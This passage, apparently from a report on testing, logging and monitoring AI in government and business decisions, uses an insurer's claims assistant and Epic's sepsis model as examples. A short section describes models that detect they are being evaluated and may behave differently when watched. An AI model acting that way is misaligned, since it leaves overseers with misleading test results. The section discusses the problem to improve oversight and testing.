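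The phrase "principal basis" can be read in many ways. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from the director of the government's personnel office, gives the fullest interpretation. Its test is what actually justifies the decision. An AI's summary is not a principal basis if an official reads the application, weighs it against the criteria and records her own reasons. It is one if officials approve the output without looking at the underlying record, even though a human has signed. By that standard, whether the insurer's claims assistant is a principal basis depends on whether handlers read the file or accept a refusal within four seconds.

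An agency can avoid the duty to measure by showing that its officials exercise independent judgment, but it can hardly know that they do unless it measures how they work. Kupor's memo partly recognises this. For screening applications, it asks for sampling to establish accuracy, and its model form commits the agency to revisiting the label if audits show that human review isn't working. But the memo is guidance on hiring only and adds no requirements to OMB's.

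Human review can also weaken after an agency has decided whether to apply the label. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), published in October 2026, attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the Agriculture Department. If an agency withheld the label because a person checks each case, it should apply the label when it loses the people who do the checking.

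*SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes an inspector general's advisory on an SBA pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The pilot was missing from the agency's AI inventory. The inspector general considered it high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, so it had no procedure for settling the disagreement. It has since accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

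### Downgrades: correction or escape?

Brookings reports that in 2024 agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes, while in 2025 they had to flag AI that was a principal basis for outcomes. Flagged uses rose from 351 to 445 but fell from 16.5% to 12.3% of all uses. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of these, 175 kept a risk label, 32 lost it and eight gained one. Roughly 144 of the uses flagged in 2024 had no match, so the true number of downgrades could be well above 32.

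In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Nine were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded uses included machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices.

More labels changed around the deadline of 3 April 2026. FedScoop found that the Energy Department relabelled two uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and that the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled one, a records management system.

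These may well have been corrections. An office assistant and a records system do not obviously decide anyone's rights, and the veterans' health service did not label its chat tools high-impact either. OMB's memorandum expressly allows for AI that plays a part in a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the result. Agencies also kept the label on 85% of the matched uses that had it, which suggests they were not evading the rules on a large scale.

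The argument that agencies changed labels to escape the duties rests on timing and incentives. Energy and the EPA changed the labels just as the duties fell due, and the organisation that would have to do the work also decides whether it is necessary. That decision is now subject to a weaker check, because the 2024 instructions left it to the chief AI officer, whereas the 2025 memorandum lets another official decide and then notify the chief AI officer. The label change for the FBI's threat triage system is also hard to explain as the correction of an error. The system's ranking influences which threats agents look at first, and a low-ranked threat may never receive the human judgment that is supposed to be the real basis for the decision.

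Some of the variation is probably due to confusion. Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not apply the high-impact label when an output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, applied it to uses whose output was not the "sole basis". Brookings also found that one Justice Department office listed a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend as high-impact, while another listed what appears to be the same tool without that label. Sorelle Friedler, the former White House adviser, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision process at all. That test would be easier, but it would also cover many office assistants and leave the available testers less time for each system.

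The 32 downgrades and eight upgrades don't show whether agencies relabelled systems honestly, because a narrower definition would produce that pattern even if every agency did. The agencies' written determinations would be better evidence. If the changes were honest corrections, each should come with a dated description of the workflow and of what the official relies on, and similar systems should get similar labels. Relabelling should also be about as common among uses that already had their safeguards in place as among those that did not. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination with its justification, but its 2025 reporting instructions explain only how to publish waivers.

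An agency could also test the claim of independent judgment directly by giving officials closed cases in which some of the AI's outputs have deliberately been made wrong. Officials who work from the record will catch most of the errors. If officials adopt the errors instead, the AI's output is a principal basis for their decisions and the system needs the label.

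## Testing a system on local work before relying on it

When a system's label calls for testing, the supplier can usually offer a test score, but that score describes the supplier's cases. Suppose the claims assistant wrongly recommends refusing 1% of valid claims for burst pipes and 6% of valid claims for storm damage. If the valid claims in the supplier's test are 90% burst pipes and 10% storm damage, the supplier can accurately report an error rate of 1.5%. If our insurer covers a windy coast, where the split is even, the same product will wrongly recommend refusing 3.5% of its valid claims.

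Users differ too. The supplier may have tested with sharp photographs, while policyholders send dark ones taken from a ladder. Public benchmarks, which are standard tests anyone can run, often leave out real users. Some benchmarks for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) use simulated customers instead. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that intended users may give up on an agent even if it passes every benchmark.

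The result also depends on what people do with the output. For example, a wrong refusal does little harm if the handler reopens the file, and a correct warning doesn't help someone who had already noticed the problem. The best-documented example of these differences is a hospital product.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

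Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the same model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

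The counts are more informative than the AUC. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis. Clinicians gave antibiotics in good time anyway in 660 of the 843. That leaves 183 stays in which an alert might have helped, or one in every 38 flagged.

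Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure came from differences in how Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical use. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

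A later Michigan study supported Singh's explanation. When the researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Much of its apparent accuracy may have come from signs in the data that doctors already suspected sepsis.

Epic released a second version in 2022 with a different definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development began in February 2021, four months before the 2021 study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted the work. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92,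 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the supplier's figure held up, probably in part because Epic and the researchers now used the same definition of sepsis. All four health systems had also tuned the model to their own past patients.

Local testing was still necessary. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

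The old sepsis model is an unusually bad case, but not the only bad one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 independent studies of Epic's models.

| Epic model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
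| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to prompt end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

A buyer could not have guessed from the middle column which figures independent studies would support. The comparison is rough, because some of those studies covered narrow groups. Two of the three end-of-life studies looked only at cancer patients, and the third, which covered a much broader group, found 0.82. The averages also hide large differences between hospitals. Across nine hospitals in one network, the first sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even a test at another hospital in the same network is a poor substitute for a local test.

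### Running a local evaluation

The first step is to define the failure that matters, precisely enough for two people to agree on whether it happened. For our insurer, that failure is a recommendation to refuse a claim that the policy covers. The insurer must also decide how to treat a recommendation to investigate a valid claim, which delays payment but may not prevent it. In this example, it counts those separately.

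The definition of the outcome being predicted can change a test's result a great deal. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's second model on 198,494 hospital encounters and scored the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under the three definitions.

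The insurer then draws a random sample of recent claims, including those with illegible estimates and missing photographs. It should record how many claims it excludes and why. In the four-site sepsis study, the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a particular blood test had come back. At Michigan, that removed 30% of all sepsis cases, so an alert setting that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

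Next, senior handlers settle the correct outcome of each claim. Two should judge each claim independently, without seeing the original decision or the assistant's recommendation, and a third can resolve disagreements. Scoring the assistant against last year's decisions would mark it right for repeating a handler's mistake and wrong for correcting one, although it would be much cheaper. Epic's first model had a similar flaw, because its developers dated sepsis from when clinicians recognised it.

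The graded sample also gives the insurer a baseline. Suppose 400 of its 500 claims are valid, and the original handlers wrongly refused 12 of those, or 3%. The insurer then sets a pass mark for the assistant. The whole 95% confidence interval for the share of valid claims it wrongly refuses must lie below 3%. The insurer writes this down before running the assistant because the people who championed the purchase will be tempted to accept almost any result.

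### A worked example, and how many cases it takes

The assistant recommends refusing 8 of the 400 valid claims, an error rate of 2%. The sample could have been lucky, and the interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a standard method that works for small percentages, with p as the observed rate, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

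interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

= (0.0248 ± 0.0145) / 1.0096 = 1.0% to 3.9%

The assistant fails because the upper end of the range is above 3%. It may well be better than the handlers, but 400 cases are too few to show it. Comparing the two claim by claim leads to the same conclusion. Suppose both got the same three claims wrong, the assistant alone got another five wrong, and the handlers alone got another nine wrong. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about four times in ten.

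More cases narrow the interval, but slowly. Halving its width takes roughly four times as many.

| Valid claims tested | Wrong refusals | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 400 | 8 | 2% | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 2% | 1.4% to 2.8% |

With 1,600 valid claims, a result of 2% would pass. But an assistant whose true rate is 2% will sometimes score worse by chance, and with this sample it would fail about one time in three. To give it a four-in-five chance of passing, the insurer needs about 2,000 valid claims. The insurer should calculate the sample size before the test, because adding cases until the assistant passes makes it more likely to pass by chance.

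Grading 2,000 claims twice is expensive, but the insurer doesn't have to grade them all, because a wrong refusal can occur only where the assistant recommends refusing. The insurer can run the assistant on a few thousand past claims and have the handlers grade every recommended refusal, mixed with a few hundred of the other claims to estimate the total number of valid ones. Mixing them also keeps the handlers from knowing what the assistant recommended. Estimating that total adds some uncertainty, but usually much less than the small number of wrong refusals does.

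A small organisation may have only fifty cases to test a system on. If it finds no failures in them, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. (With no failures in n cases, the upper limit is about 3 divided by n.) That result may be enough to rely on a tool that drafts meeting notes, but not on one that refuses claims.

Checks for bias need even more cases, because each group needs a large enough sample. If 40 of the 400 valid claims came from tenants and the assistant got one of those 40 wrong, the confidence interval for its error rate on tenants' claims would run from 0.4% to 13%. The insurer could not tell whether the assistant makes more or fewer errors on tenants' claims than on everyone else's, and would have to deliberately sample more claims from tenants.

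Testing on past claims also can't show whether the assistant works with the live data feed. Dutta and colleagues addressed the same problem with a silent trial in nine hospitals. For more than five months, the model scored current patients, and the hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. The insurer could do the same for a few weeks. It could then show handlers the recommendations for a randomly chosen half of new claims and compare the final decisions in the two halves to learn how handlers respond.

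### How often hospitals test locally

The best national figures on local testing come from US hospitals. A study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota drew on a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had used their own data to evaluate the models for accuracy and 44% had used it to evaluate them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

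The other 39% probably include hospitals that had tested some of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the federal health IT office, uses the same survey and reports that 63% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for accuracy in 2023, and 80% had checked at least a few. Nong's 61% is close to the first figure, so it probably leaves out hospitals that checked only a few. A later paper from the same research group, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), also counts a hospital as evaluating only if it covers most or all of its models.

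For 2024, Chang and colleagues had answers from 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI. The last column is approximate because it is what remains after subtracting the published answers.

| Check on the hospital's or health system's own data | All or most models | Some or few | Don't know | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | about 3% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | about 5% |
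| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% | about 3% |

The share of hospitals that reported testing all or most of their models rose in one year by eight percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. Very few hospitals said they had tested none of their models. Far more said they didn't know, although the survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

The improvement came from hospitals that belong to a larger group, where the share that had checked all or most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%. Among independent hospitals, the share went from 44% to 41%. Independent hospitals probably have fewer analysts, and they may also assume that a widely used product has already been tested enough elsewhere.

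These figures are likely to overstate how much hospitals know about their models. About half of the hospitals responded, and nobody checked their answers. The questionnaire doesn't define what counts as an evaluation, so a hospital that looked at fifty patients and one that looked at fifty thousand can give the same answer. It also doesn't ask whether the test for accuracy or bias took place before launch or what the results were. A hospital can also count a test on data from its wider health system, so a small rural hospital may report a local check that used mostly patients from a city hospital in the same group. The nine-hospital sepsis results show how misleading such a check could be.

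The figures also exclude generative AI, which has since overtaken predictive AI in hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was drafting clinical notes from recorded conversations. The paper reports which tools hospitals use and who supplies them, but not how many hospitals test them.

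### How teams test agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how teams test agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilots and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or pilots.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. The other five had built their own test sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. In the survey, 39% of respondents had compared their agent with the people or software that did the job before, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

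Some of the reasons are practical. In regulated fields, teams spent months collecting and labelling cases. A team whose agents help clinicians get insurers to approve treatment learned of mistakes only much later, from delayed approvals or financial losses. One AI agent used in human resources had replaced a mix of software and manual steps, and nobody had an overall error rate for the old process.

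According to the abstract, 74% of teams depend primarily on human evaluation. Only 31 people answered that question, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 57% to 86%. They could also choose several methods, so the answers show that they use human checking but not whether they mainly depend on it. In much of this checking, an expert must approve each action before the agent takes it. That can prevent harm, but it produces an error rate only if someone counts the rejections.

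Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and through events for people who build agents. They present the results as qualitative evidence, not as estimates of how common each practice is. Teams at such events are probably more interested in testing than most, yet few had a test set. An organisation that buys an agent should not assume that its developers had a test set.

### Models that suspect a test

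Unlike the sepsis model, some recent models can reason about why someone has given them a task, which makes them harder to test. Rao and colleagues noted in their NIST report that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. The difficulty is greatest in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often in a staged situation where it could do otherwise.

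If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but if it suspected one in nearly every case, testers would have few other cases for comparison and would struggle to tell whether its behaviour changes. This is a serious problem for audits that look for worrying tendencies before a model's release. The safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on such audits and other kinds of oversight, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

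An ordinary workplace test is less likely to be distorted by a model suspecting that it is being tested. A closed claim that reaches the assistant through the usual software and in the usual format looks much like a live one. The test also mostly measures whether the assistant can read a policy correctly, and suspecting a test does not give a model an ability it lacks. The assistant might still take more or less care than usual if it suspects a test. The insurer's 2% is therefore good evidence of what the assistant can do, but somewhat weaker evidence of what it will do in everyday use.

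The insurer can reduce the difference by removing obvious signs of a test, such as invented customer names and suspiciously round sums. It can also grade a sample from the first weeks of live use in the same way and compare the error rates. A gap would show that the test result no longer reflects performance in live use, though it would not prove that the model had recognised the test, because the mix of claims may also have changed.

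The assistant's ability to detect that it is being tested matters more if the insurer later turns it into an agent that can pay claims itself. The test must then cover what the agent does, such as whether it stays within its spending limit when a customer pleads for an exception. To avoid sending real money, the insurer has to disconnect the payment system or replace it with a dummy, and the agent may detect the change. The insurer should have the payment software enforce the limit, however well the agent does in the test.

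## Keeping the records that measurement depends on, including for bought systems

In a test before launch, someone chooses the cases and records the answers. Once the assistant is in daily use, the insurer can measure little about a past claim unless the software saved the details at the time. Suppose the insurer refuses a customer's storm claim in March. She complains in September, and a senior handler agrees that the policy covered the damage. The insurer now wants to know why the assistant recommended a refusal and how many other customers this happened to.

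### What a usable log contains

| Item | In the refused claim | Question the insurer cannot answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Form, photographs and estimate as they stood that day | Did the assistant misread a photograph, or did the photograph arrive later? |
| Model version and settings | Product release 4.2, running a model dated January | Did wrong refusals rise after an update? |
| Instructions | The text sent with every claim, including a line on wear and tear added in February | Did the insurer's own wording cause the error? |
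| Documents retrieved | Last year's edition of the policy | Did the assistant apply the wrong terms? |
| Tools called | A weather lookup that returned normal wind data | Did another system supply bad information? |
| Output | The summary and the recommendation to refuse | What did the handler have in front of her? |
| Human changes | Handler accepted the refusal and edited one sentence of the letter | Does human review catch errors? |
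| Outcome | Complaint upheld in September, claim paid | How many refusals were wrong? |

In this example, the retrieved document caused the error. An analyst searches the log for every claim in which the assistant used the old policy after the new one took effect, and finds 140. If the log didn't record the retrieved document, she would see a clear photograph and a wrong recommendation, and would probably blame the model. The insurer might then change supplier without fixing the problem.

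The assistant may run more than once on the same claim as new photographs arrive, so all eight items need to share a run number as well as a claim number. The insurer's other systems need to copy that run number. The outcome is the hardest item to attach because it is recorded months later, in the complaints or payments system. If that system holds only a name and a date, analysts have to match records by hand. The claims they fail to match will often be reopened or transferred ones, which are more likely to contain mistakes, so the measured error rate will be too low.

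*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes two invented cases. In one, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. In the other, a health system finds delayed follow-up of abnormal test results after visits where clinicians had used an AI assistant to draft their notes. Investigators in both cases need to know which version of the system and which settings were in use. They also need a record of human decisions, such as who approved the launch, for which users, and who allowed an exception. The researchers write that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, engineers' tools and email threads, but they don't count how many.

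They also propose a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each entry carries a fingerprint, a short code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so if someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. Someone able to rewrite the whole file could recompute every fingerprint, so the insurer should regularly give the latest one to an outsider to keep. The researchers have built only a proof of concept, and they acknowledge that such a log shows the order of events but not their causes. To find out whether the February instruction caused wrong refusals, the insurer would have to run the same claims with and without it, which requires having saved both versions.

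### Why logs are incomplete

The items usually sit in different places. The insurer's claims software holds the form, the supplier's servers hold the model version, and a third company may run the document search. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops had difficulty logging across infrastructure split this way. If one service drops entries when it is busy, or its clock is a few seconds out, nobody can later be sure which document led to which recommendation. A shared run number solves much of this if every service passes it on.

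A full log also duplicates the customer's file, including photographs of her bedroom and a list of what burglars took. Workshop participants asked how to review logs without invading privacy. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that timestamps and activity details can help outsiders identify a person even when the log omits the name. The law may forbid sharing such data without consent, and a supplier may be unable to share logs because of privacy promises to its business customers.

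The insurer can reduce these risks by keeping less, but each way of doing so rules out some later questions.

Sampling is the simplest approach. If the insurer keeps full records for a random 10% of claims, it can estimate how often things go wrong, but there is a 90% chance that it has no record of the claim behind the September complaint. It would do better to keep full records for every claim where the assistant recommended refusal or the handler overruled it, plus a random 10% of the rest. Analysts must then count each claim sampled from the rest as ten, or refusals will look far more common than they are.

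Redaction removes names and addresses. If it also removes postcodes, the insurer can no longer check whether the assistant treats people in poorer districts worse. Replacing each postcode with a broad income band keeps that check possible.

Aggregated summaries, such as weekly counts of recommendations by type of claim, carry less privacy risk, and the insurer can share them more easily. But nobody can regrade individual recommendations from a count, and a summary may not answer questions that arise after it was designed.

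Retention limits harm measurement most when outcomes arrive late. If the insurer deletes logs after 90 days, the record of the March claim disappears about three months before the complaint. The insurer should start the retention period at the outcome and make it long enough for complaints to arrive. After that it can delete the photographs and text but keep the version, recommendation, decision and outcome, which are enough to show a trend. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging fingerprints and redacted summaries that point to fuller records with tighter access controls. A fingerprint can show that a surviving photograph is the original but cannot restore a deleted one.

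### What each side sees in a bought system

Logging is harder when the deployer did not build the system, and this is common. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal uses for which agencies gave development details. Most entries in the 2025 inventory lacked these details, so the share across all deployed uses could be quite different. The figure also reflects only who developed the system, and a tool that an agency built itself may still run on a commercial model.

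The supplier of the claims assistant knows which model version and hidden instructions produced each recommendation, but only the insurer eventually learns whether the claim was valid. The insurer may never see which version was used, in which case neither company can calculate each version's error rate without the other's data.

Ojewale and colleagues propose that suppliers share signed references to their logs, along with version numbers and fingerprints. The assistant's supplier could attach these to every recommendation without revealing its instructions. The insurer would see that the instructions had changed on 3 March, and an auditor could later check the supplier's copy against the fingerprint.

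Suppliers may also withhold test results. Participants in the NIST workshops said that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that some companies have reasons not to disclose unfavourable findings. A supplier's summary is a poor substitute for the full results if it omits the definitions and exclusions, which mattered greatly for the sepsis models.

### When the supplier changes the system

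Suppliers may alter a model to improve safety, cut costs or change their infrastructure, often without notice, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often this seems to happen. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next pieces of text. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared each run of 24 readings with the previous 24 and flagged only large differences.

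The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of about one per endpoint every 14 months. They detected none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the 37 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

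Some of the changes may have been harmless. The method cannot distinguish new hardware from a new model, or an improvement from a decline, and one of the 37 changes was probably a superficial one in how the model's text was encoded. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for asking the model 100 algebra questions every hour. But it works only where the supplier reveals the probabilities, which was the case for 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. A buyer of a finished claims product would probably not see the probabilities.

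The insurer can ask for a fixed version, where the supplier promises to keep serving the same model under a dated name. Chauvin and colleagues note that customers have no practical way to verify that the supplier keeps this promise. The promise may also cover only the model and not the software around it, which can matter just as much.

Three such changes made Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, worse for some users in March and April 2026, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The service that lets other companies use the models directly was unaffected. A Claude Code customer who had logged only the model's name, Opus 4.6, would have seen no change in the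 log.

Anthropic had announced the first change inside the product. Its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems that users reported. Only a broader set of tests later showed that the instruction on length had caused a 3% drop on one test. The bug would have been particularly hard for a customer to catch, because rerunning test cases in fresh sessions would never have triggered it. A useful test has to run the product the way staff use it, including breaks within a session.

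Change notices make such faults easier to trace. *You've Changed* (2025) points out that when an application suddenly behaves differently, developers who know that the model has changed can check the model first. The same notices can announce new AI features, which are easy to miss in an inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, acquired maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot it had not asked for.

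### Rerunning the same test cases

Because notices may never arrive, the insurer should keep a standing set of graded claims and rerun it on a fixed schedule as well as at every announced change. It can start with the 500 claims it graded before launch. Suppose the old version wrongly recommended refusing 8 of the 400 valid claims and the new version 16. Four of these errors are common to both, so the new version corrects four old errors and makes 12 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in 13. With a set of this size, even a doubled error rate is therefore not conclusive, but it is a good reason to delay the update and read the 12 claims.

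The insurer should also run the old version twice to see how much its answers vary when the version hasn't changed. The supplier has to keep the old version available alongside the new one for a few weeks to make this possible.

GSA does something similar for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to several companies' models. Officials told GAO that they run leading models through a set of performance tests over time, partly to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

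According to GAO, OMB's guidance on buying AI says that data for independent tests should resemble live data and should not be accessible to the supplier. The second condition is hard to meet strictly if the system runs on the supplier's servers, since every test claim has to go there. The insurer can still keep the correct answers to itself, forbid the supplier to train on its data, and replace part of the test set each year.

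### Contract terms, and how many deployers have them

Good figures on how many deployers have secured these rights are scarce. The most relevant evidence is a letter of 30 April 2026 from Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2026), to the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises. According to a passage quoted by Charltons Quantum, contracts often lacked specific provisions on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes to data handling. APRA also criticised an overreliance on suppliers' presentations and summaries. The quoted wording doesn't show what share of contracts had these gaps, but these firms are closely supervised, and there is little reason to expect better contracts in less regulated industries.

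Teys and Gordon (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, advise companies to require notice of model updates, define which incidents the supplier must report, and secure audit rights. They also tell companies to monitor and enforce those terms. For the insurer, useful terms might look like this:

| Term | What to ask for | Fallback if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Log access | Run number, version and retrieved documents for every recommendation | Save inputs and outputs on the insurer's side |
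| Changes | Thirty days' notice, with the old version still available | Rerun the test set every month |
| Testing | The supplier's results with definitions and exclusions, and permission to test | Test locally, if the licence allows it |
| Incidents | Prompt notice of faults, including those found at other customers | Compare notes with other customers |
| Audit | Access for an independent assessor | None that is comparable |
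| Leaving | A searchable copy of all logs | Export the logs every month |

The fallbacks matter because large providers of language models rarely negotiate, according to Lewis Silkin's *Global Legal Insights new chapter on AI procurement is now out* (2026). The insurer may get better terms from the company that makes the claims assistant, but that company cannot pass on a notice it never received from the developer of the underlying model. Clayton Utz's *APRA's AI letter* says that APRA expects firms to map their suppliers' important suppliers as well.

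GAO's review includes two cases in which contracts left out these terms. To meet its deadlines, FEMA, the US disaster agency, used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps communities plan for hazards. It then could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. Officials running Maven, a military programme that analyses images to identify potential targets, said their early contracts lacked the requirements they needed to hold suppliers to account. They are now adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts. GAO selected 13 purchases for variety, so its review doesn't show how common such gaps are.

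OneTrust, which sells governance software, and the media company ISMG surveyed 180 executives and managers. PPC Land reports that 31% cited monitoring and logging as a control they had in place, while 35% said monitoring tools gave them complete visibility of how their organisation used AI. The second figure should not be higher than the first, so respondents probably understood the questions in different ways. Some may have meant security software that records which AI sites staff visit. That software would not help the insurer explain a refused claim.

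## Monitoring a system while it is in use

With usable logs, the insurer can check the assistant's work every week instead of only before launch. Monitoring is a loop of six steps:

1. Choose an indicator, such as the share of recommended refusals that are wrong.
2. Draw a sample, for example 200 of last week's recommended refusals.
3. Obtain the ground truth for each one, or a substitute for it.
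4. Estimate the true rate and how uncertain it is.
5. Compare the estimate with the threshold.
6. Act on the result, and start again.

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources. They found many automated tools for collecting data, detecting changes and sending alerts, but deciding what to measure, investigating alerts and responding to them still depend heavily on people.

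### Choosing an indicator

The easiest indicators to obtain are those the software already records. Any IT department can chart server load, response times and outages from the first day, because nobody has to decide what counts as a right answer. But an AI system can produce a wrong answer as quickly and reliably as a right one. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as failing silently, making wrong decisions rather than crashing. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) also points out that a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use stay normal. Every server chart would have looked normal while the insurer's assistant was applying last year's policy to 140 claims.

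Asking users for ratings takes almost as little effort, but few people give them. Rao and colleagues report that a participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. At the insurer, the ratings would also come from the wrong people. The assistant's users are claims handlers, who may give it five stars for a clear summary that saves them ten minutes, even if its recommendation is wrong. A customer whose valid claim it refuses is never asked for a rating, and may not know that the policy covered the damage.

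Uptime and user ratings are still worth collecting, since an outage delays payments and a sudden drop in ratings is an easy way to spot a possible problem. The danger is that organisations monitor nothing else. Workshop participants called this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good.

The insurer can avoid it by starting from the harm and working backwards. The harm is a valid claim that goes unpaid because a handler accepted a wrong recommendation from the assistant. An upheld complaint is close to the harm but arrives months later. A wrong recommendation is further from the harm, because a handler may catch it, but the insurer can find it within days, so it makes sense to track both. The rate at which handlers overrule the assistant is available immediately but is hard to interpret, because it falls both when the assistant improves and when handlers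 stop reading the files.

### How many outputs to review

Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the assistant's letters contains another customer's details. If a reviewer reads n randomly chosen letters and each has a probability p of containing the fault, the chance of finding at least one faulty letter is

1 − (1 − p)^n

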